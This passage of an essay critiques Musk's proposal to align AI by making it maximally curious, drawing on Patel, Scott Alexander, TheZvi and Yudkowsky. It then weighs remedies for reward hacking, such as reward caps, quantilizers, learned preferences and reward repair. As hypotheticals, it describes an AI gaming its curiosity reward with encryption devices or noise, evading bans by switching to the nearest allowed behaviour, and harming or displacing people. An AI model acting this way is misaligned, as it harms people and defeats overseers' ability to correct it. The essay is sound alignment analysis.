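In his most recent interview, published by Tablet magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk also praised a different objective. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of selected passages, he recalled an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico where someone suggested that an AI should maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as people don't harm one another. He called this a very good idea. Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people should try to "imbue AI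 with those values", meaning freedom of action and thought.

This objective at least refers to people, whereas an AI maximising curiosity would value them only as something to study. But the objective is also a short formula, and the argument about unforeseen maxima applies to it too. An AI that counted the actions open to each person could raise the total by offering everyone a billion shades of paint.

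Musk's original proposal has some merit. Extinction permanently destroys information, so a curious agent has a reason to preserve people. An agent maximising smiles or paperclips lacks that reason. Training an AI to say things it doesn't believe also seems dangerous whatever its goals are. But honesty and curiosity are separate properties, and Patel pointed out that an AI could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to people about what it had done.

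### More interesting than what?

Scott Alexander replied to the 2023 version in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He likes the idea of an AI whose goal is to understand the universe, but doesn't think that goal alone can make it safe. He observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but that this rarely benefits the flies.

An AI that found people interesting might find their suffering as interesting as their happiness, or might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually know enough about them to move on. Alexander compares this with scientists who built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and went back to measuring how long rats struggle before they drown. He also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. A curious superintelligence might instead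 dissect a few thousand people and run simulations.

These possibilities are speculative, but they follow from the difference between preserving something and treating it well. Experiments usually teach more than watching, because an experimenter can change one thing at a time. A stronger drive to learn about people would therefore give an AI more reason to interfere with them. Human scientists are curious about people too, but other considerations mostly keep them from dissecting living ones.

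Patel raised a related problem in 2026. He said that people try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees expand their territory. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. His example supports survival in small numbers, on land that people don't need more for something else, which is much less than the flourishing civilisation he hopes for. Sympathy for animals may also explain the protected zones better than curiosity does.

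In the most important exchange, Musk said that people are more interesting than rocks, and Patel asked why an AI would find them more interesting than everything else it could make out of the same matter. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would increase the number of identical robots only very slightly, and would lose the information about how humanity might develop.

A maximiser would take even a negligible gain. Suppose robots elsewhere in the galaxy supply an AI with 10²⁰ units of whatever it counts as interesting. Earth with people on it supplies 5, and Earth covered in machines for studying cellular automata would supply 50. The extra 45 units are negligible compared with 10²⁰, but the AI has to do something with Earth, and the machines give the higher total. People would be safe only if the AI ignored such small gains, or if keeping people on Earth supplied more units than any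 other use of the planet.

Musk replies by appealing to variety, since he thinks many copies of the same robot would be dull. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a post on the blog TheZvi, makes the same objection and adds that we have to consider what would maximise the goal, not only compare people with trivial alternatives. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, since happy, healthy and free people are an inefficient means of producing truths.

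TheZvi also notes that Musk moves between two goals, understanding the universe and observing interesting things. An AI that wants to know where humanity is going can be most certain of the answer if humanity goes nowhere. This is the dark-room problem on a larger scale, because a reward for accurate beliefs favours a simple future. A reward for new discoveries avoids that problem but draws the AI to whatever supplies discoveries fastest. "Curious" could describe an AI with either reward, and Musk's proposal doesn't specify which.

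In his latest interview, Musk gives a reason for AI to keep people that is unrelated to curiosity. Digital intelligence may turn out to be fragile, whereas people are resilient in Earth's environment, so they could serve as a safeguard (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most*). That reason would hold only until the AI had a more reliable safeguard.

Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. Reinforcement learning rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many goals could produce the same behaviour during training. An AI might send probes to Neptune's moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easier to know completely. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children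 because children would make things more complicated.

He also expects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a "curiosity-superstimulus", something people find boring but that scores extremely high. For definitions based on complexity, he suggests random noise as an example. The noisy TV and the encryption device fit his description, though only the noisy TV has appeared in experiments.

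Alexander's claim that these problems make curiosity a worse goal to attempt than others is less convincing, since he admits it is speculative. His practical argument doesn't depend on that claim. Musk could order an obedient AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, but he couldn't change his mind after building an AI whose only goal was curiosity. Alexander also sees little evidence for the fear that a moral AI would flip into its opposite. He adds that if this danger were real, a curious AI could flip too, and replace human cities with boring moon dust.

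### Curiosity with restrictions

A designer who accepts these objections might still keep curiosity as one value among several, so that the AI cares about people's welfare and also likes to learn. But simply adding the two together brings back the problem of how much weight to give curiosity. At Schmidhuber's estimate of human sensory input, an encryption device saves about 8.64 billion bits a day. If a day of useful work is worth 1,000 units on the AI's other values, each bit must have a weight below about one ten-millionth, or the AI will prefer the device to the work. An AI with ten times as many sensors would need a weight ten times smaller.

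A limit on the reward would be safer. If only the first 1,000 bits saved each day counted, the AI would have little reason to sacrifice anything important for curiosity. However, the encryption device could supply those bits in less than a fiftieth of a second, and the AI wouldn't be curious for the rest of the day. Curiosity would be harmless but not useful, and protecting people would depend entirely on the AI's other values.

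Designers could also optimise less. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, unless designers give up optimising rewards altogether, they must prevent reward hacking by either restricting the set of policies or limiting optimisation. One method the paper lists is the quantilizer. In its simplest form, it ranks the things an ordinary agent might do by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. If an ordinary explorer would build an encryption device on one day in a million, and q is 1%, the quantilizer builds one on at most one day in 10,000.

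This method works well against options that merely waste time, since losing one day in 10,000 hardly matters, but less well against options that do permanent damage. If the agent has a one in 10,000 chance of taking such an option each day, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is 63%. The method also limits what the agent can discover, because the agent only does things that an ordinary explorer would sometimes do.

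Laidlaw and colleagues give a reason for staying near ordinary behaviour, where a proxy may correlate with the true objective. Optimising the proxy alone can break that correlation. Yudkowsky also favours milder optimisation, combined with tasks of limited scope, but doesn't consider mildness enough on its own. An option that scores fairly well on U may still have a low V, so the agent could choose a mediocre encryption device.

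A more ambitious alternative is to have the AI learn what people want. A model of human preferences would probably include a dislike of being dissected, which no curiosity formula contains. Curiosity could still help if the designer directed it at learning these preferences. For example, an AI that is equally unsure whether someone wants tea or coffee gains one bit by asking, and none by studying cellular automata.

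But learned preferences are also a proxy. Skalse and colleagues consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable, and advise using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, where people can check the policy before deploying it. They acknowledge that reward hacking has usually been avoidable in practice so far. Yudkowsky warns that a large and complicated learned objective may have its maximum in an unexpected place too, especially after the AI becomes more capable.

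The last option is to forbid each bad behaviour as it appears. Yudkowsky expects the agent to move to the nearest behaviour still allowed, which often isn't good either. If the designer bans encryption, the agent can use a random-number generator whose seed it looks up later, and if the designer bans that too, it can postpone its learning. Something similar may have happened to the maze agents, which explored hardly any better after researchers removed their gadget.

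*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a more systematic version, which uses feedback to correct a faulty proxy. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the corrected reward does at least as well on the true objective as a reference policy. This guarantee would be enough for many purposes, though it is weaker than the one Skalse and colleagues studied, because it allows a higher proxy score to go with a lower true score as long as the true score doesn't fall below the reference policy's.

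Correcting a curiosity objective in this way requires someone who can tell valuable learning from worthless learning. This is easy when the agent only watches encrypted zeros, but much harder when nobody else understands its discoveries. The designer must also remain able to make corrections. Researchers can always stop a video game and change the reward, but Musk himself doubts that people could control an AI far more intelligent than they are.
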